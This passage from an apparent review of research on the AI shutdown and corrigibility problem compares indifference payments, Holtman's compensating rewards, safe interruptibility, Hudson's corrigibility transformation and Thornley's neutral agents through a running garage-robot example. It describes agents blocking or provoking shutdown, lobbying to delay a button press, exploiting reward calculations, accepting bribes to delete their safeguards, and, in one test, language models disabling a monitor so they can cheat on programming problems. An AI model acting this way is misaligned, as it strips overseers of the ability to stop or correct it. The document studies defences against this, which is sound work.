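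Such an AI has no reason to ignore or block a shutdown request, but it has a strong reason to cause one, which the third of the 2015 requirements rules out. Conitzer recognises that it might do so in a terrible way, such as blowing up the world, building other AIs to make sure that it stays off, or spending a long time arranging favourable conditions first. He proposes giving it a harmless way that is also the easiest. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can affect. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple off switch just outside it. Any dangerous ability should be enough to open the inner sandbox. For example, a single visit to a certain public website might open it, so that an AI that gained free access to the internet could switch itself off at once.

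In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had already proposed AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that their proposal can overcome the 2015 paper's worry that such AIs would manipulate people into pressing the button. Conitzer addresses manipulation by adding puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person, so an AI that could manipulate its overseers would solve the puzzles instead.

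This works better against skilled manipulation than against plain bad behaviour. A garage robot can smash flowerpots, and a chatbot can insult its users until they switch it off, without any dangerous ability. Conitzer also suggests promising to shut the AI down once it has done a reasonable job, which would give it a reason to work. But if the owner stops the robot for smashing his pots, it still gets the shutdown it prefers, and if he leaves it running to avoid rewarding it, he loses the use of his off switch.

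Thorstad's exception for agents heading for catastrophe doesn't cover Conitzer's AI, which shuts down because of its abilities, even if everything it was about to do was harmless. Conitzer accepts this drawback, arguing that people should want to shut down any AI whose abilities make them uncomfortable.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that developers will finish testing an AI between those two levels before trying a stronger one. It also assumes that this AI will immediately escape and press the switch, and that the developers will then stop building stronger AIs. The proof takes only a few lines because these assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion, and Conitzer presents it to show how much has to go right.

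Even if the AI presses the switch, it may do so at a bad time. Conitzer describes an AI that fails to escape for so long that people come to depend on it, and then finds a way out. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never, so it is less likely to switch itself off in the middle of a task.

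## Extending indifference to many timesteps

A payment of 20 units is the right size if the owner stops the garage robot after one period of work, when it has earned 10, because the total matches the 30 it would have got for finishing. The same payment is too large after two periods, when the robot has earned 20 and ends up with 40. The robot therefore does best if he stops it after the second period. It will give up 2 units to smash flowerpots in that period so that he stops it, because that leaves it with 38 instead of 30. If it expects a request after the first period, it will shut the door to block that request and then smash the pots to bring about another, which leaves it with 36.

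Cutting the payment to 10 makes stopping after the second period worth 30, the same as finishing. But stopping after the first period is then worth only 20, so the robot goes back to shutting the door. The payment has to equal the value of the remaining work, which is 20 units after one period, 10 after two and nothing at the end.

### Recomputing the payment at each timestep

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, has the agent calculate this payment itself at the timestep when the request arrives. He scores each timestep with a reward function, and the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for slightly less. The task reward R_N applies until the principal presses a button, and the shutdown reward R_S applies from then on. For any situation x, let V_N(x) be the most the agent could still expect to collect if R_N applied for ever, and let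 V_S(x) be the same for R_S. When the press comes in situation x, the agent receives a single payment:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

After the button is pressed, the agent's best policy under R_S has value V_S(x), and the compensating reward brings the total to V_N(x). As with the 2015 formula, the agent's later actions don't change the compensating reward, so the agent shuts down.

To see what happens before a press, let W(x) be the value the agent assigns to a situation in which nobody has pressed the button yet. It picks the action with the highest expected value of:

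- R_N + γ × V_N(y), if the press comes in the next situation y
- R_N + γ × W(y), if it doesn't

Here γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. When no timesteps remain, W and V_N are both 0. With one timestep left, the press therefore makes no difference, so the agent maximises its task reward and W again equals V_N. The same argument applies to each earlier timestep, back to the start.

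If standing still earns the garage robot 0 under R_S, the compensating term is 20 after one period and 10 after two. Not interfering with the request is worth 30 whenever the owner asks, and shutting the door or smashing the pots still reduces the robot's utility by 2. The robot therefore accepts a request at any point in the job, even though its task utility was fixed before the job began.

The 2015 formula averages over futures without a button press, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that a press is coming. When Holtman ran into this in a simulation, he set the undefined value to zero, and the agent tried to delay the press. His own compensating term starts from the situation in which the button has already been pressed, so he never has to consider what would happen if it hadn't been.

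This also removes most of the incentive to press the button after bad news. Holtman simulated a gamble that either doubles a factory's output for one timestep or reduces it to nothing, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent using the 2015 formula took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent turned it down when the chance was below 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, it took both the gamble and the arm, because the arm carried no penalty.

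### A car factory that lobbies

Holtman's main example is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 timesteps. In each timestep it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its capacity on lobbying. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth timestep. Holtman sets how far each act of lobbying moves the button press, and the agent knows exactly what its actions will lead to.

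Without the balancing term, the agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press. If each act of lobbying delays the press by two timesteps, the agent lobbies every other timestep from the sixth onward, and the button is never pressed. If each act delays it by five, lobbying once every five timesteps is enough. With the balancing term, the agent builds petrol cars for six timesteps, accepts the press and switches to electric cars, at every lobbying strength Holtman tried.

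He also tried to stop the lobbying by manually changing what an electric car earns after the button press. In these runs, each act of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 timesteps. Of the seven values he tried, only 2.0 stopped the lobbying, because the factory then earns as much after the press as before it. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Someone would have to set this value before switching the agent on, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it.

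Indifference has a drawback even when it works. The agent can predict exactly when the button will be pressed, but it plans as though it would go on building petrol cars forever. Holtman gave it the option to halt production for one timestep and build a line that would double its petrol car output. The agent built the line even in the sixth timestep, just before the button was pressed, and never used it.

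This matters for a shutdown in the middle of a task. If the garage robot plans as though it will finish, it may spread everything across the drive in the first period, even if it knows the owner is about to stop it. It will stop when he asks, but he will have to deal with the mess unless R_S also rewards the robot for tidying up.

### What Holtman proves and what he assumes

Holtman proves that before a press his agent takes exactly the actions of an agent that has only the task reward, and that after a press it takes exactly the actions of one that has only the shutdown reward. The proof rests on three assumptions:

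1. The agents in the comparison act in ways that keep their reward functions intact.
2. A reward function gives the same score whichever reward function the agent holds.
3. The rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever reward function the agent holds.

The agent can gain reward by making the third assumption false. Suppose it builds a device that inspects its reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds R_S there alone. The real agent holds a combined function, so the device never goes off. But the agent calculates V_S by imagining a version of itself that holds only R_S, and for that version the device does go off. This lowers V_S and raises the compensation for shutdown, so the agent lobbies for an early button press to receive it sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. It exploits the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which Arbital had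 warned about. In his improved version, the imagined agent also holds the combined function, so the device doesn't go off in the calculation either. The proof for this version needs only a form of the first assumption.

Even that assumption fails in one simulation, where a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the compensating reward from its own code. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent holds out for about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that a very large penalty would lead an agent in the real world to devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. Such a penalty would also make the agent easy to blackmail.

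Holtman concludes that his agent can meet all five of the 2015 requirements. His theorem establishes two of them: the agent shuts down after the button is pressed, and it does its task until then. To keep the agent from blocking or causing a press, he relies on designers to make interference difficult. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and people would stop the agent by ceasing to send them. The agent would have to steal or crack the signing key to fake the messages.

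For subagents, Holtman adds a penalty that applies whenever an agent following R_S would be unable to earn some minimum amount. The penalty is the same with or without a press, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. In the hoist example, it would make the robot include the stop function, because R_S gives a very low score to a load swinging over the owner's head. But it works only for harm that R_S measures. A subagent that builds only petrol engines doesn't trigger the penalty, because R_S counts only finished cars. Holtman expects that capable agents will usually want to be able to stop their subagents anyway, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but it gives them a reason to keep control for themselves, not for the principal.

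The same penalty deals with a problem missing from the 2015 list of requirements. In one run, something will disable electric car production at the tenth timestep unless the agent gives up one car at the third. The agent gives up the car if it has the penalty, but not if it has only the payment, because then it plans as though it will never need to build electric cars. Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it will need to shut down successfully.

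He also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the calculated amount, which resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of leaving it a small stake in what happens after the switch. The agent then avoided building a subagent that it couldn't stop, but also started to lobby a little.

### Lobbying for other reasons

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with a terminal that people can use to change the agent's reward function as often as they like. The terminal could accept spoken commands, such as "Fetch me some coffee". Whenever the function changes from p to i, the agent receives V_p − V_i, with both values calculated at that moment.

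Suppose the owner tells the garage robot after one period to wash the car instead. The rest of the garage was worth 20 and washing the car is worth 6, so the robot receives the difference, 14. If the owner then stops it halfway through the car, with 3 units still to earn, it receives 3. Holtman proves that the robot acts at each timestep as though its latest instructions will never change, as long as the terminal works properly. He also proves that the robot is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal in future, under a further condition about isolating the terminal from the rest of the world.

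But he found a case in which an agent that meets all six requirements still manipulates people. Holtman's *New paper* (2020), the post that announced this work, explains that people's use of the terminal may be correlated with other events the agent does care about. By managing those events, the agent may also influence how people use the terminal.

For example, suppose the garage robot can work faster when the owner goes shopping, because he takes the car out of the drive. The robot gains 3 units from working faster and loses 2 by persuading him to go, so it persuades him. While he is out, he can't see it throwing away his mother's furniture, so he doesn't ask it to stop. The robot gains nothing from the fact that he doesn't ask, but he has still lost his chance to do so. Such a robot would fail Carey and Everitt's test for vigilance.

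A reader of the announcement raised another problem. To calculate the compensating reward, the agent has to predict what would happen if someone used the terminal and it had no effect. People would probably respond by trying to fix the agent, and the prediction would include those attempts. The agent would then have a reason to avoid situations in which anyone uses the terminal. Holtman replied that the agent plans like a hypothetical agent whose reward function never changes, and that the reader seemed to be describing the same remaining incentive to manipulate.

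The effect can be large enough to make the garage robot block a request. Suppose that if the robot ignored a request after the first period, the owner would stand in the doorway and make the remaining work worth 15 instead of 20. The robot never ignores him, but it calculates its payment as though it would, so it receives only 15. It ends up with 25 if a request comes and 30 otherwise. With an even chance of a request, not interfering is worth 27.5. Shutting the door to block the request is worth 28, so the robot does that.

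The designers could instead give the robot a reward equal to what finishing would have been worth if the owner had never asked. That would restore the missing 5 units, but the robot would have to model a world in which he hadn't asked, as Olah and Taylor's rule requires. Holtman suspects that better versions of this reward exist, and that they would have to use particular features of the agent's environment.

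### Learning from interrupted experience

Holtman's simulated agent knows from the start how its world works. An agent that learns by trial and error also learns from every interruption. Suppose the garage robot spends each morning clearing either the front of the garage, worth 10, or the back, worth 8. Half the time it goes to the front, the owner makes it stand still and it earns nothing. It therefore earns an average of 5 at the front, so it may learn to work at the back, where nobody stops it.

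*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses this bias by calling a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates. The Sarsa algorithm values a move by the action the agent takes next, so the mornings spent standing still lower its estimate for the front. Q-learning values a move by the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. Once the robot has reached the front, the best action is to clear it, so the estimate stays at 10. The paper shows that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a modified Sarsa can be as well.

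Hudson objects that this works only if the agent's description of its situation leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signal. If the robot can distinguish "at the front" from "at the front and told to stop", Q-learning will give the second situation a low value, and the robot will learn to avoid the front. It may also learn that a closed door keeps it from being told to stop. Safe interruptibility is therefore useful for training a robot that doesn't understand its off switch, but much less useful for one that does, such as a robot that can anticipate a shutdown request in the middle of a job.

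### Paying the agent as though it could refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation is meant to work even when the agent understands its off switch perfectly. It converts a task goal into a new goal that passes his test for corrigibility. The test requires that the agent's best actions be the same whether or not the changes the principal requests take effect. The transformation works for any goal under which remaining unchanged has no value in itself.

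1. Every action comes in two versions that do the same thing in the world. One refuses any change that the principal requests through the approved channel during that timestep, and the other accepts it. Refusing is free.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total task utility it would collect from then on if it took the version that refuses.
3. The agent receives this prediction as an immediate reward, whichever version it takes, and it cares about no later reward.
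4. If it takes the version that accepts, it also receives a small bonus, δ.

In Hudson's notation, Q(s, a0) is the prediction for taking action a in situation s and refusing changes. The reward is Q(s, a0) for refusing and Q(s, a0) + δ for accepting. With δ set at 1, the garage robot's choices in the first period look like this:

| First-period choice | Predicted task utility if it refuses | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting |
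|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the request alone | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Block the request | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| Cause the request | 28 | 28 | 29 |

A robot that can refuse a request to stop without penalty gains nothing from closing the door, so it won't lose 2 units to close it. Any positive bonus is then enough to make it accept, because it receives the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not the owner asks. It therefore has no reason to smash the flowerpots. In the second period, the robot makes new predictions and again prefers to accept, so the designers don't have to calculate how much it would lose from a request.

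The agent can receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. It then can't gain by changing its own beliefs or goal, because the change would come too late to affect the reward. It also has no reason to build an arm that presses the button after tails. If it refused the press, it would get 10 after heads and 0 after tails, so its prediction is still 5.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal passes his test and that, until a requested change arrives, the agent earns as much as it would have under the original goal. The second result assumes that the world responds to the agent the same way whichever goal it has. Hudson thinks any difference would probably favour the transformed goal, because people are more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct.

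The transformation doesn't remove reasons to interfere that have nothing to do with the request, such as keeping out a draught. The robot also leaves the stop function out of the hoist, because it predicts 30 without the function and 29.9 with it.

Hudson addresses the hoist with an extended version that covers subagents and successors. An agent can refuse changes to any agent it creates, and to any agent those create in turn, so a change to one of them needs the approval of all its predecessors. The agent's reward is based on what would happen if it refused all these changes. If it creates an agent that doesn't follow the same rules, it receives a penalty larger than anything it could gain by doing so.

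The designers therefore need a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what it means to create one. He also notes that if the rule greatly reduces the agent's expected utility, the agent has a strong reason to look for loopholes. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties because of this weakness.

### Trained agents on a grid

Hudson trained small neural networks on an extended version of the grid with the shutdown tile. The agent now has to cross two tiles on its way to the target, each of which shuts it down 90 per cent of the time. One tile represents the approved channel and the other an unauthorised one, and each has a button that disables it. Hudson wants the agent to disable the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the approved one. He trained each type of agent 64 times. With both tiles active at the start, the results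 were:

| Type of agent | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the approved tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0.0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Standard training | 6.3% | 10.9% | 87.5% |

Since the approved tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request they received. When Hudson disabled that tile in advance, all of them reached the target. The agents that couldn't refuse most resemble the original garage robot, which obeys every request it receives. Most of them learned to go to the button first.

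In another experiment the agent picks fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggers a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. On grids with plenty of fruit, Hudson reports acceptance rates of 97.7 per cent for the transformed agents and 5.1 per cent for standard ones. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the request, picking an average of 0.3 pieces of supervised fruit, compared with 7.8 for standard agents. Giving agents a large reward for accepting, instead of the transformation, produced an acceptance rate of 96.4 per cent when fruit was plentiful. When fruit was scarce, that rate fell to 74.4 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for the transformed agents.

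These results show that small networks can learn the transformed goal, at least with some help. In the shutdown experiment, Hudson first trained the agents on examples of the best routes to the buttons and the target.

A later version of Hudson's paper adds a test in which language models had to cheat on programming problems without being caught by a monitor. When they could switch the monitor off, Kimi-K2.5 did so on 87.5 per cent of the problems and GLM-5-Turbo on all of them. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, and the rates fell to 3.1 per cent and zero. This is weak evidence for the transformation, because Hudson explicitly told the models to leave the monitor on.

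### Objections to the transformation

The transformation is harder to apply to a large learning system than to a small grid, because most large systems adjust the probabilities of actions instead of looking up the single best one. Hudson's algorithm handles this by sampling several actions, averaging their predicted values weighted by probability, and making actions more likely if their predicted values are above this average.

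The agent also needs to learn what happens when it refuses, which could take a lot of practice and be safe only in a simulation. Starting with a model that already predicts the world well could shorten this stage. But Hudson notes that once an agent always accepts, it stops gaining experience of refusing, and he suggests having it still refuse with a small probability. A robot trained this way would occasionally refuse to stop in the middle of a job, which its owner may not like.

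If the predictions are wrong, the agent still prefers accepting to refusing, because the same prediction appears in both rewards and only the bonus separates them. But a wrong prediction can make the robot close the door. If it mistakenly expects 31 units with the door closed, it closes the door and then earns its bonus for being willing to accept a request it can't hear.

A trained system may also have only picked up habits that earned it reward in the past, rather than learned to pursue reward. Hudson expects the transformation to help even then, because every action in training reinforces accepting changes and none reinforces giving up reward to avoid them. The argument about incentives also relies on the agent choosing actions for what they cause. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about its own behaviour at other times might choose differently. Designers could train it to reason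 causally, but the effect of that training might not last.

The owner who would stand in the doorway is a problem here too. Refusing carries no direct penalty for the robot, but its prediction for refusing includes what he would do next. Leaving the request alone is again worth 27.5 and blocking it is worth 28. The bonus is the same for both, so the robot shuts the door to block the request. It still passes Hudson's test, because shutting the door would also be its best action if the request had no effect, since the owner would stand in the doorway anyway.

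## Removing or ranking preferences instead of balancing them

With compensation, the garage robot leaves the door open only while two amounts balance, and an error of a few units can give it a reason to close the door. Designers could avoid this balancing by building an agent that has no preference about when it stops, or one that ranks obedience so far above its task that no amount of work could make up for blocking a request.

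### Why a useful agent cares when it stops

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can tamper with a shutdown button. These theorems cover more agents than the 2015 results because an agent's preferences only have to meet a few conditions, and the agent need not maximise expected utility.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause it, provided that:

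1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It predicts what it would choose at the next timestep, and uses the prediction to judge its options now.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
4. It doesn't care about moving probability between outcomes that it finds equally good.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
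6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

The second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will often have a preference about the button. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Any improvement to one of two equal options breaks the tie. Thornley imagines an agent that can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same, at most 6 of these pairs can be ties, so it prefers one trajectory to the other in at least 30.

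Tampering usually costs something, as when the garage robot spends 2 units to shut the door, so one might hope that a high enough cost would put the agent off. The third theorem shows how much an agent may be willing to pay. Write (50, shutdown) for a trajectory in which the agent finds 50 facts at the first timestep and then shuts down. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second timestep to 50 at the first. Then:

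1. It prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown).
2. It is indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown), because an extra timestep without any facts adds nothing.
3. It therefore prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown).

The agent would give up all 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutdown at the second. In the general version, Thornley compares a trajectory that continues past some point with one that ends there. If a patient agent prefers to continue, it is willing to give up some utility earlier to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If it prefers to stop, it is willing to do the same to cause a press, and if it is indifferent, it is willing to do either. A more patient agent will give up more utility.

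This matters for shutdown in the middle of a task because the agent has time to act before the request comes. If the garage robot knew that the owner would stop it after the first period, it would give up as much as 20 units to prevent that. A robot that cared only about the current period would give up nothing, but it would also never spend that period preparing for the next one. Thornley considers making agents somewhat impatient, and notes that a more patient agent is more useful but will also give up more to influence the button. Designers would have to ensure that tampering always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

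Thornley also considers training the agent to dislike tampering. Like the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, the aversion might cover only the methods that the designers thought of. It could also be too weak, holding throughout training but failing when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. He argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out either problem, and that a patient agent may give up a lot to get round its own aversion.

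### When the request comes first

Thorstad questions two assumptions behind the first theorem. In his amended model, the shutdown request can come first, and it changes what the agent believes. If people emphatically tell the agent to stop, it should think it more likely that carrying on will end badly, and it may then prefer to shut down. The request also gives it a new reason to object to tampering. An agent may not care whether it has touched a button nobody has mentioned, but if it cares about what people want, it will care whether it touched the button after they told it to stop. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but he thinks a separate argument is needed to show that they would carry on to a catastrophe after a clear warning.

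Both points are strongest for catastrophes, Thorstad's subject. An owner who asks a robot to stop clearing out a garage may only want some quiet, so the robot learns little about the value of the work. In the running example, the robot also shuts the door before the owner has said anything.

Thorstad discusses only the first theorem. Thornley's result about patience doesn't assume indifference to tampering. It does assume indifference between two trajectories with the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. An agent that cared about its owner's wishes could violate this assumption, or it could count those wishes as part of its utility. Either way, someone would have to show that it cares enough about them to give up 20 units of work.

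### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It has many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. The garage robot would prefer finishing with 30 units to finishing with 28, and stopping after one period with 10 units to stopping after one period with 8. It would have no preference between finishing with 30 and stopping after one period with 10, even if the designers raised the 30 to 3,000.

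Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had been indifferent at first, they would have preferred the mint with chips to the pistachio. Thornley defines an artificial agent as having a preference between two options if it always chooses the same one, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. He suggests training the agent by giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, while keeping it from remembering which lengths it chose before.

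In practice, an agent's actions usually make several trajectory lengths possible, each with some probability. Thornley therefore extends the rule so that the agent has preferences between two options only if they make exactly the same lengths possible. He adds a condition that he expects any competent agent to meet: it won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, a customer who lets a wheel pick the flavour of his free ice cream, and who likes all the flavours on it but prefers none, won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

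Together these two conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Suppose two options make the same lengths possible. If one is at least as good as the other for every length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, regardless of how likely each option makes each length.

Suppose the garage door lets a request through 0.1 per cent of the time, and that smashing the flowerpots leaves the same small chance that the owner doesn't ask. The robot then compares:

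| First-period choice | Task utility if it stops after one period | Task utility if it runs for three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the request alone | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Block the request | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Cause the request | 8 | 28 | 36 |

If the run lasts three periods, the robot gets 30 units by leaving the request alone and 28 by blocking it. If the run lasts one period, blocking also loses the robot 2 units. The only benefit of blocking was that it made the longer run more likely, and the robot now ignores that benefit, so it has no reason to block.

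### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality does not rank two options when one is better for short trajectories and the other for long ones. Suppose the robot can sort its tools first, earning only 4 units in the first period but 18 in each of the next two. Clearing straight away earns more if the robot stops after one period (10 units against 4), but sorting first earns more if it runs for all three (40 against 30).

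Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles such cases. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X, given that the trajectory has length l. When X and Y make the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X over Y if:

sum of u_l(X) over all those lengths > sum of u_l(Y) over the same lengths

Sorting its tools first scores 44 and starting straight away scores 40, so the robot sorts first, however likely a request is. A robot that maximised expected utility would sort first only if the chance of a request were below 62.5 per cent.

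The sums need a common scale, because nothing so far says how a unit in a short trajectory compares with a unit in a long one. Thornley borrows a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The designers train the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of gambles, for example so that, when a short and a long trajectory are equally likely, it will accept one unit less in the long one for one unit more in the short one. He also assumes that the agent's preferences among gambles of any single length follow the standard axioms of expected utility. For the tools, the proof then goes as follows:

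1. Make sorting slightly worse for both lengths, at 3.9 and 39.9, and make the two lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the robot prefers the original version of sorting to this one.
2. Move 7 units from the long trajectory to the short one, which gives 10.9 and 32.9. The robot is indifferent to this change.
3. The result beats starting straight away, with its 10 and 30, for both lengths. By Neutrality, the robot prefers it.
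4. By transitivity, the robot prefers sorting its tools to starting straight away.

An agent like this behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect how long it will run. It can still accept losses now for gains later, but it won't give anything up to run for longer.

### Lengths that an action rules out

In the original version of the garage example, the closed door stops every request. If the robot leaves the door open, it may run for one period or three, but if it shuts the door, it will certainly run for three. Neutrality doesn't apply because the two options make different lengths possible. The robot has no preference between them, so it chooses at random and sometimes shuts the door.

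Thornley replies that a competent agent will never consider any length impossible. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. There is always some chance that the owner shouts loudly enough or comes in through the window. The definition depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for an agent that handles probabilities well. A robot that rounded 0.1 per cent down to zero would go back to choosing at random.

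Hudson objects that such an agent may be guided by tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command. Suppose the owner tells the garage robot to stop after the first period, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the shutdown mechanism fails. In the moment it has left, the robot can either put the lawnmower back under cover, which is worth 1 unit if it stops now, or lay out tools for the second period, which is worth 5 units if it carries on. Under Neutrality+, the robot compares 1 with 5 and ignores how unlikely it is to carry on, so it lays out the tools and leaves the lawnmower in the rain.

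Thornley's common scale is a partial reply, because the designers can use it to give some lengths less weight than others. But they set the scale before the job begins, when a three-period run may be quite likely. After the owner's command, such a run is almost impossible. If the designers give it a weight low enough for the robot's situation after the command, the robot will neglect the later periods from the start.

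Another reply uses a definition that Thornley introduces for a different purpose. He doesn't want a neutral robot to walk in front of cars, so he suggests measuring a trajectory's length only up to the moment the robot receives a shutdown signal. A collision then doesn't shorten the trajectory, so the robot still has a reason to avoid one. Under this definition, the owner's command fixes the length when it arrives, so the trajectory is equally long whether the robot obeys the command or ignores it. But the robot may then prefer the trajectory in which it goes on working, so it needs a separate reason to obey.

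### What a neutral agent overlooks

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown may also do things that make people want to stop it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Working carries a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the next timestep, and stealing carries a 99 per cent chance. If the agent survives, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent survives, so the agent steals, and earns its user about $3 on average instead of $100.

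Thorstad compares this reasoning to arguing that you should never pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you haven't paid. That argument is bad because not paying makes jail more likely. He makes the same complaint about experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random between short and long runs. Even if the long run offers far more coins, these agents often choose the short one, and there is no limit to how much they can lose by doing so.

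Thornley replies that people can stop a reckless agent and retrain it to dislike stealing, since the agent won't give anything up to resist. This is a fair answer when the damage is small enough to repair. But the garage robot's owner can't rely on the threat of shutdown to deter bad behaviour. Although the robot won't smash a flowerpot to get itself stopped, it will smash one to save a little time, however angry that makes the owner.

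Neutrality+ also shares a fault with the 2015 formula. In the coin example, the arm that presses the button after tails raises expected utility from 5 to 10 in the runs that continue, so a neutral agent has a reason to build it. Thornley argues that the agent would have to commit itself before the toss, that this uses resources, and that the way that uses the fewest will usually be easy for people to spot.

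Neutrality also doesn't prevent an agent from interfering with shutdown when it loses nothing by doing so. The robot shuts the door if that keeps out a draught. Thornley describes an agent that builds a factory on top of its only off button because that site is the most convenient, and he recommends several independent ways of shutting the agent down. The robot would also still leave the stop function out of the hoist to gain 0.1. Thornley expects that agents needing help will make copies of themselves, which would also be neutral, but the hoist isn't a copy of the robot.

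### A penalty without an exchange rate

A designer who wants the door to stay open even when there is a draught has to give the robot a reason to keep it open. For an ordinary task maximiser, any penalty above 8 units deters blocking the request, because the robot gains only 8 units by blocking it. But if the remaining work is worth 2,000 units instead of 20, leaving the request alone is worth 1,010 and blocking it is worth 2,008, so the penalty has to exceed 998. If the designers don't know what the robot will find in the garage, they can't choose a penalty that is sure to be high enough.

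In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that no finite utility for shutting down is enough. They assume that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, so the robot's total utility is the sum of a utility for the task and a utility for shutting down. A fixed utility for shutting down can't always be right, because sometimes she wants the robot off and sometimes she wants it on. It has to depend on her instruction, so that shutting down is better after "shut down" and staying on is better after "don't shut down".

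The difference between obeying and evading also has to outweigh anything the robot could gain from its task. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, so enough small amounts always add up to more than a large one. Benavoli and colleagues replace them with lexicographic utilities, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only if they tie. The same method could rank a company's instructions to its chatbot above those of the chatbot's users.

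Like Thornley, they allow incomplete preferences, but they do so for the human. A person who can't compare two options may choose differently between them on different days. A robot that learns from her choices will then take her to be partly irrational, and may have less reason to leave decisions to her.

A ranking of responses to an instruction doesn't specify what the garage robot should do before the owner gives one. The designers could extend the top rank to cover blocking, for example by scoring the probability that a request would get through. But then the robot would abandon all its work on the garage to raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.91 per cent, perhaps by checking its microphones all day, because no amount of work could outweigh the improvement.

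### Five objectives with a limited task reward

Nayebi uses large but finite weights instead, and limits how much the agent can gain from its task. He first considers agents that maximise a single reward, added up over time with later rewards counting for less. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns 0 for ever. It can tamper with its reward, after which it earns more than twice the highest normal reward at every timestep. There are also catastrophic states, which people would hate but which earn a positive reward.

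Much of this follows from the assumptions, since the reward is wrong about catastrophes from the start and tampering pays more than anything else. Nayebi presents the result as a reason to separate the agent's objectives. In order of priority, they are:

1. Deference. The agent scores +1 if it waits for the human's approval before acting, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. Access to the switch. It loses points for any change that its action makes to how well it expects the off switch to work.
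3. Truthfulness. It scores +1 if all its messages are true, and −1 if any is false.
4. Caution. It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. The task. Its reward lies between −B and B.

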